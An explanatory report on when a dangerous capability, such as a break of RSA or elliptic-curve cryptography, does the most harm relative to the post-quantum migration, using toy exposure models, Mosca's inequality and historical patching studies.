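# When a Dangerous Capability Arrives: Before, During or After a System-Wide Migration

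## What is being replaced, and why the date of an attack could matter

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep data secret and to show who it came from. As of December 2026, the organisations that run the internet are partway through replacing some of the cryptography it uses. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography still in use.

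Bank logins, phone calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids all depend on that cryptography, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The replacement began because large enough quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families of algorithms that most of the internet uses to exchange keys and prove identity. The new algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, rest on different mathematics, and the two companies report that the weaknesses do not affect these algorithms.

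The companies also report that the weaknesses "have always existed", so someone could have found them in 2016, or no one might have found them until 2036. Would the discovery have done more harm in 2016 and less in 2036?

If an attack had come in 2016, the owners of vulnerable systems would have had no good replacement to switch to. According to computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) was worried about quantum computers by 2015, but no standardised and carefully examined replacement existed then. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, released the first ones in 2024. By 2036, US federal agencies should have finished switching, because an executive order moved their deadline from 2035 to 2030, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant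 encryption*.

The obvious answer, yes on both counts, may be wrong. A discovery in 2016 would probably have started the replacement sooner, and less of the world's business ran over the internet then. Also, "should have finished" is a forecast that depends on a great many organisations with other priorities.

### What the parts do, and what an attacker gains by breaking them

A cipher uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone who has the key can read it. A symmetric cipher such as AES uses the same key to scramble and unscramble. An attacker who breaks the cipher can read a stolen disk or a recorded call without the key.

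A "break" can be anything from a slight weakening of an algorithm to an attack that could soon do harm. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft plan from NIST (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), uses the usual measure, in which an algorithm has *s* bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ˢ operations. Every bit lost halves the attacker's work. A weakness that brings a cipher down from 128 bits to 115 cuts that work by a factor of about eight thousand, but the attack still takes far too much computation to be practical. A weakness that brings it down to 60 bits puts the attack within reach of a criminal group.

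A hash function has no key. It takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Digests range from 160 to 512 bits in the set of functions that Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009) describes. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different digest, so two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing digests. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share one. The function works as long as nobody can find such a pair, called a "collision". An attacker who can find one can prepare a harmless contract and a harmful one with the same digest, and anyone who vouches for the harmless contract's digest has then vouched for both. Some uses of a hash function don't depend on collisions being hard to find, so NIST's guidelines allow that a function unfit for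 one application may be fit for another.

Symmetric ciphers require two people to share a key, and public-key encryption gives strangers a way to establish one. Each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. RSA, which dates from 1978, builds the public key from the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can calculate the private key and read everything that has been encrypted to its owner.

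In practice, two computers mostly use public-key methods to agree on a fresh key for a symmetric cipher. Cryptographers call this key agreement. The oldest version, Diffie-Hellman, uses a public prime *p* and a public number *g*. One side picks a secret *a* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵃ after division by *p*. The other picks a secret *b* and sends the remainder of *g*ᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and takes the remainder again, so both get the remainder of *g*ᵃᵇ. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5 and the secrets 6 and 9, the messages are 8 and 11, and the shared key is 9. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 11 and has to work back to one of the secrets. That takes a minute with numbers this small, so real systems use a prime hundreds of digits long or replace the numbers with points on an elliptic curve.

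An attacker who learns to work backwards can recover the key to any recorded session. Browsers choose new secrets for every session so that a thief who steals a server's long-term key cannot use it to read old conversations, but this does not help if the mathematical problem itself becomes easy. This makes it worthwhile for intelligence agencies to record encrypted traffic they cannot yet read, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". NSA (2026) warns that adversaries are already doing it.

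A digital signature also uses a pair of keys. The signer hashes a document and uses the private key to compute a signature on the digest, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A browser uses signatures to check that it has reached the real bank. A company called a certification authority signs a certificate that ties the bank's web address to the bank's public key, and the browser carries a list of "root" keys whose signatures it accepts. Phones and laptops also check signatures before they install an update. An attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate a server or sign a software update, and the victim's machine will run whatever the update contains (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

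A forger can succeed only while someone still accepts the old signatures, but a codebreaker can decrypt old messages later if someone recorded them. Moody and colleagues note that authentication holds as long as the algorithm was sound when the check took place, and that an attacker cannot go back and log in to a past session.

### From a standard to the removal of the old part

In this report, a migration is the replacement of a component throughout a system whose parts have independent owners. It runs from the first standard to the removal of the old component. Moody and colleagues estimate that full integration of a cryptographic standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

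The migration begins with a standard. Engineers at different companies need an exact description of the new algorithm so that their products work together, and they want other people to have tried to break it first. Products can then add support for it. Communication protocols need at least an identifier for the algorithm, and sometimes a redesign, since post-quantum keys and signatures tend to be larger. Cryptographic libraries and the chips that store keys must also support it. Applications depend on these components and often cannot migrate until the components have.

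The next step is purchasing, which is easy to overlook. Most organisations buy their cryptography inside something else, such as a router or a payroll system, and get the new algorithm when the contract comes up for renewal. Otto reports that new acquisitions for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Hurst suggests asking a vendor how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own firmware, the software built into it. The change may require replacing the circuit board, which a buyer needs to know before signing.

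After buying the new part, the owner has to install it, test it and switch it on. The last step is to remove the old one, and NIST has terms for how far an old algorithm's use is restricted. Owners may still use a "deprecated" algorithm at some risk. A "disallowed" algorithm is no longer permitted for the stated purpose. "Legacy use" means that owners may use the old algorithm only on material it already protects, for instance to decrypt an archive.

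The stages overlap in practice. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, switched on post-quantum encryption by default in October 2022, nearly two years before NIST released its final standards. Its side of the work was then largely done, but about three years later coverage stood at 52 percent, with the recent growth coming from browser updates, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. Adoption depends on the browser and the server both supporting the new algorithm, as Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* notes, and the two belong to different people.

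In slides for the PQCrypto 2025 conference, Cloudflare counted six years of work to bring post-quantum key agreement to about 38 percent of clients. It expected signatures to be much harder because more parties have to act: library developers, browser makers, certification authorities and manufacturers of key-storage hardware. Each has some reason to wait for the others. A website gains little from a post-quantum certificate that browsers reject, and a browser maker has little to test until somebody issues such certificates.

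Even owners who answer to one government are slow to migrate. Hurst's example is DNSSEC, which uses signatures to let a computer check that the address it has looked up for a website is genuine. The White House budget office gave US federal agencies until December 2009 to adopt it. The agencies had guidance, a pilot project for practice, and an additional deadline for submitting their plans. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's public scans still find federal domains without signatures.

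Adding the new algorithm does not remove the old one. While some browsers and servers lack the new algorithm, the rest must keep the old one available to communicate with them, so Moody and colleagues expect the two to run side by side throughout the transition. Two computers typically negotiate which algorithm to use at the start of a session. An attacker who can interfere with that negotiation may push both onto the weaker algorithm, which is called a downgrade attack. Owners must therefore disable the old systems as well as add new ones, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in an article on Cloudflare's plans. They must also replace any passwords and keys that the old systems may have exposed.

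The problem is sharper with signatures, because an owner could do 95 percent of the work and gain very little security. Suppose a browser maker adds a post-quantum root key to its list but leaves the old root on it. The browser now accepts good certificates from the new root, but it still accepts forged ones under the old root. Hurst points out that such a client remains exposed even though it already trusts the replacement. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, describes authentication as secure "only once you don't have *any* vulnerable anchors", where anchors are the root keys at which the checking ends.

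The quantity to watch is therefore the migrated share, the fraction of the system that no longer relies on the old component at a given date. Published figures seldom measure exactly this. In mid-2026 Cloudflare reported that over two-thirds of browser traffic to its network had post-quantum encryption, while the move to post-quantum authentication had "only just begun". The two-thirds figure counts connections that used the new encryption, not servers that have stopped accepting the old kind. The relevant share also depends on the attacker's aim, since a spy who wants to read traffic has to break the encryption, while a forger who wants to impersonate a bank has to break the authentication.

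### Patching as a small migration

Ordinary software goes through the same process on a smaller scale and far more often. A software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its author never intended, such as hand over a file of passwords in reply to an oddly worded request. An exploit is the request that uses the flaw, or the small program that sends the request. A patch is corrected code.

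A patch protects a system only once it is installed. In October the NSA (2026) recommended critical patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites, but whoever ran each server still had to install them. If 900 out of 1,000 owners install a patch, the exploit still works just as well on the other 100. As with ciphers, what an attacker can do depends on how many owners have acted.

A patch normally overwrites the faulty code, so installing the new part also removes the old one. This mostly avoids the long period in which a cipher and its successor run side by side. Patching also happens thousands of times a year, while the world has retired only a handful of major cryptographic algorithms, so patching ought to be the better place to look for regularities. However, a patch usually fixes a flaw someone has already found, whereas the post-quantum standards came before the machine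 they were meant to resist.

### Invention and installation

The question can be framed as a race between inventions, where what matters is whether the defence or the attack comes first. Sandberg gives an example in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on the strategy of changing the relative timing of technologies so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Sandberg argues that vaccines did not have to come after long-range sea voyages, and that they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World if they had come first.

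A footnote to the same passage complicates the example. Records of inoculation against smallpox in China go back to 1549, and the practice may be several centuries older. If it is, a defence against smallpox existed before Columbus sailed, but nobody in Mexico had it. For the counterfactual to work, someone would have had to carry the vaccine across an ocean and give it to millions of people before the disease reached them, which is much harder than inventing it a few centuries early.

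Cryptographic migrations can also take many years. According to Bellovin, the NSA urged its partners in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which were more efficient and had been available for some time. In 2015 it was still writing to partners who had not moved, and it told them not to spend much on doing so because they would soon have to move again. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses of 2026 and had good reason to take them seriously. Post-quantum standards had been available since 2024, but both companies had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, and are only now bringing the date forward to the first half of 2027.

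A defence protects only the systems that have installed it, so the claim under test is that the harm a dangerous capability does depends on the share of the system that has migrated when the capability arrives. A capability here is the power to do a certain kind of damage, such as breaking a cipher or finding exploitable flaws at scale. It arrives when someone willing to do harm can use it, which may be well after a friendly researcher discovers it. For example, a replacement for elliptic curves already existed in January 2025. If its invention were what mattered, an attack on elliptic curves arriving then would do about as much harm as the same attack arriving in January 2030. If installation matters, the later attack should do a good deal less, provided that owners have used the five years to migrate.

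## How the harm changes with the date of arrival

Calculating how much less harm the later attack would do requires a measure that accounts for both the date of the attack and the progress of the migration. Exposure does this by adding up the unmigrated share, the fraction of the system that still relies on the old component, over time from the day the attack arrives. If 40 percent of the system is unmigrated throughout the first year after arrival and 30 percent throughout the second, exposure over the two years is 0.7. One unit is the harm the attack would do in a year if nobody had migrated. In symbols, if *m*(*t*) is the migrated share at time *t* and the attack arrives at time *a*, exposure is the integral of 1 − *m*(*t*) from *a* onwards.

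### A toy case: ten years at an even pace

Suppose a migration starts in year 0 and proceeds at a constant rate until it finishes in year 10. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, though ten years is also the lower end of NIST's historical range. On a graph, the unmigrated share is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0, and exposure is the area under the line after the arrival date, *a*. That area is a triangle, 10 − *a* years wide and (10 − *a*)/10 high, so exposure is (10 − *a*)²/20.

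An attack that arrives in year 0 therefore causes 5 units of harm, one in year 5 causes 1.25, and one in year 10 causes none. At the halfway point, owners have replaced half of the vulnerable parts, but an attack would cause three quarters less harm than in year 0 because it has fewer targets and less time to exploit them.

An attack can also arrive before a replacement exists. If it arrives three years before year 0, the harm is 8 units, since each of those years adds a full unit. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* notes that owners can patch an ordinary security bug once they know of it, but a replacement for a broken cryptographic foundation generally takes years to develop.

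The result is sensitive to the length of the migration. If the work takes 20 years, the upper end of NIST's range, arrival in year 5 causes 5.63 units of harm, four and a half times the earlier figure.

Delaying the attack a little reduces the harm by about the unmigrated share at arrival multiplied by the length of the delay, because it removes a thin slice of that height from the left edge of the triangle. Moving arrival from year 5 to year 6 reduces the harm by 0.45, slightly less than 0.5, because the unmigrated share falls from 0.5 to 0.4 during the year. The same one-year delay would reduce the harm by 0.95 if arrival were moved from year 0, and by 0.05 if it were moved from year 9.

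Owners can also shrink the triangle by migrating faster from the start. If they finish in year 8, two years early, arrival in year 5 causes harm of 0.56, a reduction of 0.69. That is more than a one-year delay in arrival achieves, but less than the 0.80 reduction from a two-year delay. Finishing only one year early would reduce the harm by 0.36. Year for year, delay reduces harm somewhat more in this model, but the model doesn't show whether delay or faster migration is easier to achieve.

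Starting the migration a year earlier at the same pace has the same effect as delaying the attack by a year, because only the gap between the migration's start and the attack matters. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, supports the view that the start date is important. In its simulations, a Bitcoin migration that begins in 2026 finishes around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer that arrives in 2035. In the case that fails, the migration starts around 2033 and the quantum computer arrives early.

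The arrival date, treated as known so far, is uncertain in practice, and the early possible dates account for most of the expected harm. Suppose an attack is equally likely to arrive in year 0 or year 10. The average date is year 5, but the expected harm is 2.5 units, twice the harm of an attack that is certain to arrive in year 5.

Estimates of when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive vary widely. Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts. According to Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, their answers put the chance of such a machine at 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, argues that engineers who protect other people should ask whether they are certain that no such machine will exist in 2030,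 rather than when one is most likely to arrive.

### How owners respond to an attack, or to its absence

The toy case assumes that owners keep migrating at the same pace after the attack arrives, which is hard to believe. If arrival in year 5 instead doubles the pace, owners finish the remaining half in two and a half years, and exposure falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If they need a year to organise before they speed up, exposure is 0.85.

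A warning reduces exposure further. If owners learn in year 4 that an attack is coming in year 5 and immediately double their pace of migration, only 40 percent of the system is unmigrated when the attack arrives, and exposure is 0.4. A friendly researcher who finds the weakness first can provide such a warning.

The warnings of December 2026 show how uneven such a response can be. Valsorda reported working to drop the suspect elliptic curves from key exchange as soon as possible and putting the full migration ahead of everything else in cryptography. According to Hurst, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre read the same American advisory and pointed organisations back to a 2025 timetable, under which those with critical systems should finish their most important work by January 1, 2031. It still recommended a measured approach for most users. Assuming that the pace would double everywhere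 is therefore probably too optimistic, at least while the attack remains theoretical.

Owners can also respond to good news by slowing down. Suppose someone delays the capability from year 5 to year 6, and owners put off their own work by a year in response. The migration is still only half finished when the attack comes, so exposure stays at 1.25 units and the delay gains nothing. If owners put off their work by six months, about half of the gain remains. If they put it off by two years, the delay raises exposure to 1.8 units.

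There is some evidence that engineers set their pace by the expected date. Valsorda was drafting an article that advised rolling out post-quantum key exchange immediately but taking time to adapt protocols to the larger signatures, which was sensible with a deadline of 2035. When estimates of the necessary hardware fell and 2029 became a serious possibility, Valsorda abandoned the draft and recommended shipping the signatures as they were. An engineer who hurries when the date moves closer might well relax when it moves away, although one engineer's change of plan is weak evidence of how far a whole industry would slacken.

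### Secrets that someone has already recorded

The triangle fits an attack on live authentication, where the forger's opportunity ends with the migration, but it doesn't fit the decryption of recorded secrets. Hurst points out that even if both ends of a connection upgrade next year, anyone who recorded today's traffic will still have their copy.

In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the attacker first records encrypted traffic by tapping a cable or getting help from an internet provider. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, note that this collection raises no alarm and leaves no trace. They rehearsed the attack on four common protocols. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the software to log the private values that one would recover. They then rebuilt the session keys using only those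 values and the recorded traffic, and the keys matched the originals in every mode they tested.

The cost of archiving data fell by roughly 95 percent after 2010, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues conclude that a state could easily afford to store the traffic it records. Their estimate leaves out the cost of getting access to that traffic, which may be considerable. The attacker must also decrypt the recordings. An older way of using RSA protects many sessions with one long-term key, so an attacker who recovers that key can read all of them. Newer protocols create fresh secrets for each session, so the attacker has to break the sessions one by one.

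A slow attack is therefore a smaller threat to recorded conversations than to signatures. Valsorda warns that breaking even one key a month could be catastrophic. With one broken key, an eavesdropper might read a single conversation protected by a modern protocol, but a forger might obtain a root key that millions of browsers trust.

The method does not require a quantum computer, because a mathematical shortcut that runs on ordinary computers would let adversaries decrypt the same archive. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA release about adversaries who will decrypt their collections "once the capabilities become available". *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) interprets these capabilities as including breakthroughs in AI.

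### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep information confidential for a long time have to migrate sooner than others. Under Mosca's rule, the data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years the migration will take, and *z* is the number of years until the attack becomes possible.

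Until the migration finishes, *y* years from now, some data still travels under the old cipher. The last of it must stay secret for another *x* years, so if the attack arrives within *x* + *y* years, an attacker who recorded that data can read it while it still matters. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023) calls *x* the shelf-life time, *y* the migration time, and the time until the attack arrives the quantum threat time. It treats the rule as a way for an organisation to judge how urgent its own migration is. A hospital that must keep records confidential for 20 years and needs 5 years to migrate is already late if the attack is 15 years away.

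For live authentication, *x* is close to zero. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which concerns the protocol behind secure web connections, therefore measures the risks to key agreement and signatures separately. The risk to key agreement depends on how long the data must stay secret, while the risk to signatures depends on how long certificates and root keys remain in use.

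NIST's plan allows for the same difference. According to a summary from NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, guidance for particular applications may call for quantum-resistant key establishment before NIST disallows the old methods in general.

The inequality gives only a yes or a no. Shaw criticises it for applying a binary rule to a single estimate of the date, and Blanco-Romero and colleagues object that it ignores what the attack costs the attacker. The toy case can show how much the harm differs between the two answers.

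Suppose that secrets matter for ten years, that people send them at a steady rate, and that an attacker records everything. One unit of harm is now a year in which the attacker can read every secret that still matters. The attack arrives in year 10, just as the migration finishes and every live connection is safe. A secret sent in year 1 had a 90 percent chance of using the old cipher, but needs to stay secret for only one more year. A secret sent in year 9 had only a 10 percent chance of using the old cipher, but needs to stay secret for nine more years. Over the ten years of recordings, the harm adds up to 1.67 units, a third of the 5 units there would have been if nobody had migrated.

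| Year in which the attack arrives | Exposure of live authentication | Exposure of secrets with a ten-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5.21 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

For signatures, "after the migration" begins in year 10. For these secrets it begins in year 20, which matches Mosca's inequality, since ten years of migration plus ten of secrecy is twenty. But the inequality does not distinguish an attack in year 10 from one in year 19, when almost no secrets would still be exposed. Delaying the attack also remains valuable for longer than it does for signatures. A delay from year 10 to year 11 reduces the exposed secrets by about 0.45 units, the same reduction that a delay from year 5 to year 6 gave for signatures.

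The figure of a third rests on the assumption that a secret loses value steadily as it ages, so an attacker who reads it in its last year gains little. Shaw assumes instead that disclosure at any point in a secret's life destroys its full value, which seems right for the name of an informant. The loss is then a half, because half of the ten years' messages were sent under the old cipher and all of them still matter. The loss is smaller if attackers record only part of the traffic. If they capture a tenth of it, arrival in year 10 causes a loss of 0.17 units instead of 1.67.

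Shaw's model expresses the same idea in dollars. The yearly cost of delaying a migration is the value of the new data sent each year, multiplied by the share an attacker can record and by the chance that the attack becomes possible while the data still matters, with an allowance for the risk that the data is stolen some other way first. In one example, an identity system's enrolment centres send registration packets that must stay secret for 50 years. Each year of delay adds about $801,000 in expected losses from future decryption, compared with $10,000 from ordinary breaches. For a banking system that keeps its records for 5 to 15 years, including future decryption raised the estimated costs but did not change which systems to fix first. Shaw's inputs are assumptions based on public documentation and have not been checked against data on actual losses.

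Shaw also finds that the arrival date accounts for only 3 to 17 percent of the uncertainty in this cost, while the value of the data and how quickly new data replaces old account for 73 to 91 percent. An organisation may learn more by working out what data it sends and how long that data matters than by refining its forecast of when the attack will arrive.

Under a single deadline, the risk depends heavily on how long secrets must be kept. *GAUGE* (2026) calculates the risk if the use of vulnerable public-key algorithms ends on NIST's 2035 schedule, with three years allowed for migration. The chance that a quantum computer arrives in time to expose a secret is about 18 percent if it must be kept for five years and about 83 percent if it must be kept for thirty. The 18 percent figure looks low compared with the survey by Mosca and Piani, whose odds would raise both figures and narrow the gap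 between them.

Some information is meant to stay private permanently, so a capability that exposes it does harm even if it arrives long after the migration. *Harvest Now Decrypt Later* (Mascelli and Rodden, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, discusses cryptocurrency ledgers, which anyone can copy without tapping a cable. The people who maintain a ledger can protect future transactions by adopting post-quantum cryptography, but they cannot recall copies of past transactions, some of which contain such information.

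### Is the middle of a migration the worst time?

During the migration, the old and new algorithms run side by side. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* lists downgrade attacks and the stripping of one signature from a pair among the risks of this period. Valsorda expects maintainers of cryptographic software to face hard choices between preventing downgrades and keeping old programs working. Services that tie a user's identity to an old key would face a worse choice if the attack came before they had finished migrating. They could leave those users open to compromise or lock them out.

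In the toy case, however, the middle is never the worst time for a lasting attack on the old system to arrive. An attack that arrives in year 3 does the same damage from year 5 onwards as one that arrives in year 5, plus two earlier years of damage. This holds for any pattern of yearly harm, not just the straight line, and even with downgrade attacks, as long as the arrival date does not change what owners and attackers do afterwards.

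The intuition may come from confusing harm per year with total harm. Suppose that the amount of business relying on cryptography triples during the ten years, while the migration proceeds as before. The harm an attack could do in a year first rises, because business grows faster than the vulnerable share shrinks. It peaks two and a half years in, at 1.13 times its starting level. An attack that arrives at this peak does 5.6 units of harm in total, compared with 8.3 for one that arrives in year 0, although someone who looked only at the current rate of damage would call the peak the most dangerous moment.

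Some further assumptions would reverse the result, including that the attack is brief. If defenders find a workaround a year after the attack appears, total harm is that year's harm. With business tripling, an attack in the third year of the migration then does slightly more damage than one in the first (1.12 units against 1.04). Without that growth, or something else that raises yearly harm in the middle of the migration, even a brief attack does the most damage if it comes at the start.

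A strong reaction to an early attack could also make it less harmful than a later one. An attack in year 0 does less harm than an attack in year 5 that prompts no speed-up only if owners complete the whole migration within two and a half years, four times as fast as planned. If owners would also have doubled their pace after an attack in year 5, they have to finish within 15 months. Such speed is hard to imagine when the products that support the new algorithm have yet to be built. A later attack also does more harm if owners grow complacent and the migration slips by more than the attack is delayed. Finally, attackers might use the extra time to prepare, so that a capability that arrives later is more powerful or in more hands.

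The analysis above concerns attacks on the old system. An attack on the replacement has more targets as the migration proceeds, and needs separate treatment.

### Who migrates first, and who never does

The harm from an attack depends on which systems have migrated, as well as how many. Suppose a tenth of the systems account for half of the possible harm. If their owners migrate first and everyone else follows at an even pace, an attack in year 5 causes 0.69 units of harm. If those owners migrate last, it causes 2.69 units. Half of the systems have migrated by year 5 in both cases, so published adoption figures would be identical.

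Governments are trying to bring about the first case. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) orders US federal agencies to migrate in order of priority and to remove as much quantum risk as is feasible by the end of 2030. The US Department of War ranks its systems by how critical they are to a mission, the impact of moving them, and how easy they are to move. Ranking by ease can put less critical systems first. A browser updates itself overnight, while industrial control equipment may stay in place for 10 to 20 years or more. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, quoted by Otto, expects the greatest difficulty in critical infrastructure, where operators may lack the money and staff to move quickly. Keyfactor sells help with such migrations, but his concern is plausible.

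There is also little reason to expect migration to proceed at an even pace. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024) points out that when parts of a system depend on one another, their owners cannot replace them all in parallel. Authentication is an extreme case. If every client kept one vulnerable root key until year 10, an attack in year 5 would cause 5 units of harm, instead of the 1.25 expected at an even pace, however much work owners had already done.

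Some parts of a system may never migrate. The same paper cites the move to a new version of the internet's addressing system, which took more than 20 years, partly because engineers avoided the change by stretching the supply of old addresses. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency warns that owners may be unable to secure some equipment bought today. Valsorda doubts the chips that certify which software a server is running will get post-quantum keys in time.

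A remainder of 5 percent adds only 0.05 units of harm a year, but it does so for as long as the equipment stays in use. After 20 years it has added a full unit, nearly as much as the total harm from an attack in year 5 of the toy case. Delaying the attack does not remove this remainder, but retiring the equipment does. DoW requires any system that cannot support the new algorithms to be retired by the end of 2030.

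The model also treats harm as accumulating every year, which is wrong for theft because a thief can steal each coin only once. If the thief takes everything vulnerable at once, the loss is the unmigrated share on the day the quantum computer arrives, and a year's delay reduces the loss only by the share that owners migrate during that year. For active owners in the toy case, that share is a tenth of the coins. *Quantum Horizon* counts roughly 2.3 million dormant bitcoins as lost no matter when the quantum computer arrives, on the assumption that nobody will move them to safer addresses.

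## When a capability counts as having arrived: evidence from software flaws

The calculations so far gave each attack a single date of arrival. In practice, people find a weakness, keep it secret, publish it and build tools around it over months or years, so the same attack can count as arriving before or after the fix, depending on which of these dates is used. Software flaws are the best evidence of how much this matters, because researchers have measured how fast owners patch them.

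### Four dates for one flaw

Four events in the history of a software flaw happen on different dates: a defender discovers the flaw, an attacker first has a working exploit, someone discloses the flaw to the public, and the exploit becomes widely available, usually because someone has released a tool that takes no skill to use. The order varies. Sometimes an attacker finds the flaw first, and defenders learn of it from the damage.

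Phf was a small program that came with two popular web servers in the 1990s and let visitors search a staff directory. It built a command for the server out of whatever the visitor typed. Its programmers tried to filter out characters that would let a visitor add other commands, but they missed the one that starts a new line. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traces the flaw's history. Jennifer Myers discovered it and posted the details to a public mailing list on February 5, 1996. In the following weeks, IBM and two emergency-response teams published advisories that explained how to correct it. In June someone released a script that used the flaw to download a server's password file, but break-ins did not rise much until August.

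The attack on phf came a few weeks before the fix if we date it by the disclosure, and three or four months after the fix if we date it by the script. Nobody knows when an attacker first had a working exploit. It could have been the afternoon of February 5, since the attack needed only an oddly worded web address, and a few break-ins happened before the script appeared.

Arrival, as defined earlier, is the date on which someone willing to do harm can first use the capability. But one attacker can rarely do all the harm a capability makes possible, so exposure also depends on how far the attack has spread. Let the attack's reach, *r*(*t*), be the fraction of the possible harm that the people who have the capability at time *t* are able and willing to do. Exposure is then the integral of *r*(*t*) × (1 − *m*(*t*)).

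Suppose that in the toy case's ten-year migration, one spy agency has the attack from year 3 with a reach of 5 percent, and everyone has it from year 7. Exposure is 0.55 units, of which the agency causes 0.10. Counting year 3 as the arrival date would give 2.45 units and counting year 7 would give 0.45, so the date of wide availability gives a much better estimate. If the agency's targets account for half of the possible harm, exposure is 1.45 units and neither date gives a good estimate. Which date to use therefore depends on whether the harm comes from a few skilled attackers with valuable targets or from many attackers.

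### The window of exposure

Schneier (2000), writing in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, described a similar curve for a single flaw. The flaw is harmless while nobody knows about it. The danger starts when someone finds it, and can be anything from nil to enormous depending on who that is. It grows when someone announces the flaw, and much faster when someone publishes a tool that automates the attack. The vendor then issues a patch, and the danger shrinks as people install it. Schneier calls the whole period the "window of exposure" and wants defenders to make the area under the curve as small as possible.

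Defenders can lower the curve by keeping information about flaws and attack tools from spreading, or narrow it by patching sooner. Schneier expected limited success from either. No country can enforce secrecy on an international network, and publishing a flaw to embarrass the vendor does not make users install the patch. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server that the company had patched a year and a half earlier.

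In Schneier's account, the patch usually comes last, after the attack tool. He allowed for exceptions and noted that a fast enough patch could prevent the tool from appearing at all. If the usual order were right, most of the harm would come from attacks for which no fix existed, and the main remedy would be to develop fixes sooner. Three months later, Arbaugh and colleagues published data that suggested otherwise.

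### Break-ins that began after the patch

Arbaugh and colleagues expected break-ins to climb until the vendor released a patch and to fall afterwards. They tested this on the 1996 to 1999 records of the CERT Coordination Center, an incident-response team at Carnegie Mellon University. They counted the incidents for every flaw in the database, picked the three flaws with the most, and read the summary of each incident. They kept only incidents in which the evidence clearly showed that an attacker had got in through that flaw.

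The three flaws were phf, one in a widely used mail server (IMAP), and one in BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses. For each, a patch was available at least a month before sites reported break-ins. Reported break-ins increased after someone automated the attack. Reports of successful attacks on phf continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the patch. Reports for BIND stopped after about six months, which the researchers attributed to closer management of BIND as part of the internet's infrastructure. They concluded that owners could have prevented almost all of the reported intrusions by installing available patches.

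The three flaws also had similar histories once exploitation began. *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* (Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues, 2000) found that the cumulative number of incidents fitted the same formula for all three, growing with the square root of the time since exploitation started. Incidents are therefore most frequent at the start but continue for a long time. If a flaw produces 100 incidents in the first four months, the next 100 take another twelve.

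The records have gaps that favour this result. Companies are often reluctant to report break-ins, and they can report only the ones they notice. A careful spy who used a flaw before anyone else had heard of it would not appear in the database. Choosing the flaws with the most reports also favours those that were exploited noisily and on a large scale. Some people were rumoured to have known about the BIND flaw for months before the advisory, but the researchers could not confirm this. If the rumours were true and any of those people meant harm, that attack arrived before the fix, even though most victims were attacked afterwards. The study is good evidence that mass exploitation came after the patch, but it does not show how much quiet exploitation came before.

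### What administrators did before and after a worm

*Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) measured patching directly, whereas Arbaugh and colleagues had inferred from counts of break-ins that it was slow. On July 30, 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use for encryption, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over the server. The library did not check the length of one part of an incoming message, so an attacker could send too much data and overwrite adjacent memory.

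Rescorla had heard about the flaw in advance and had the test ready. It sent a message that was one byte too long, which does no damage. A repaired server rejects the message, while a vulnerable one continues with the connection. Rescorla found servers by searching Google for 10,000 random dictionary words together with "https" and keeping the sites that advertised OpenSSL. After two administrators complained, 891 servers remained, and Rescorla tested each one twice a day for weeks.

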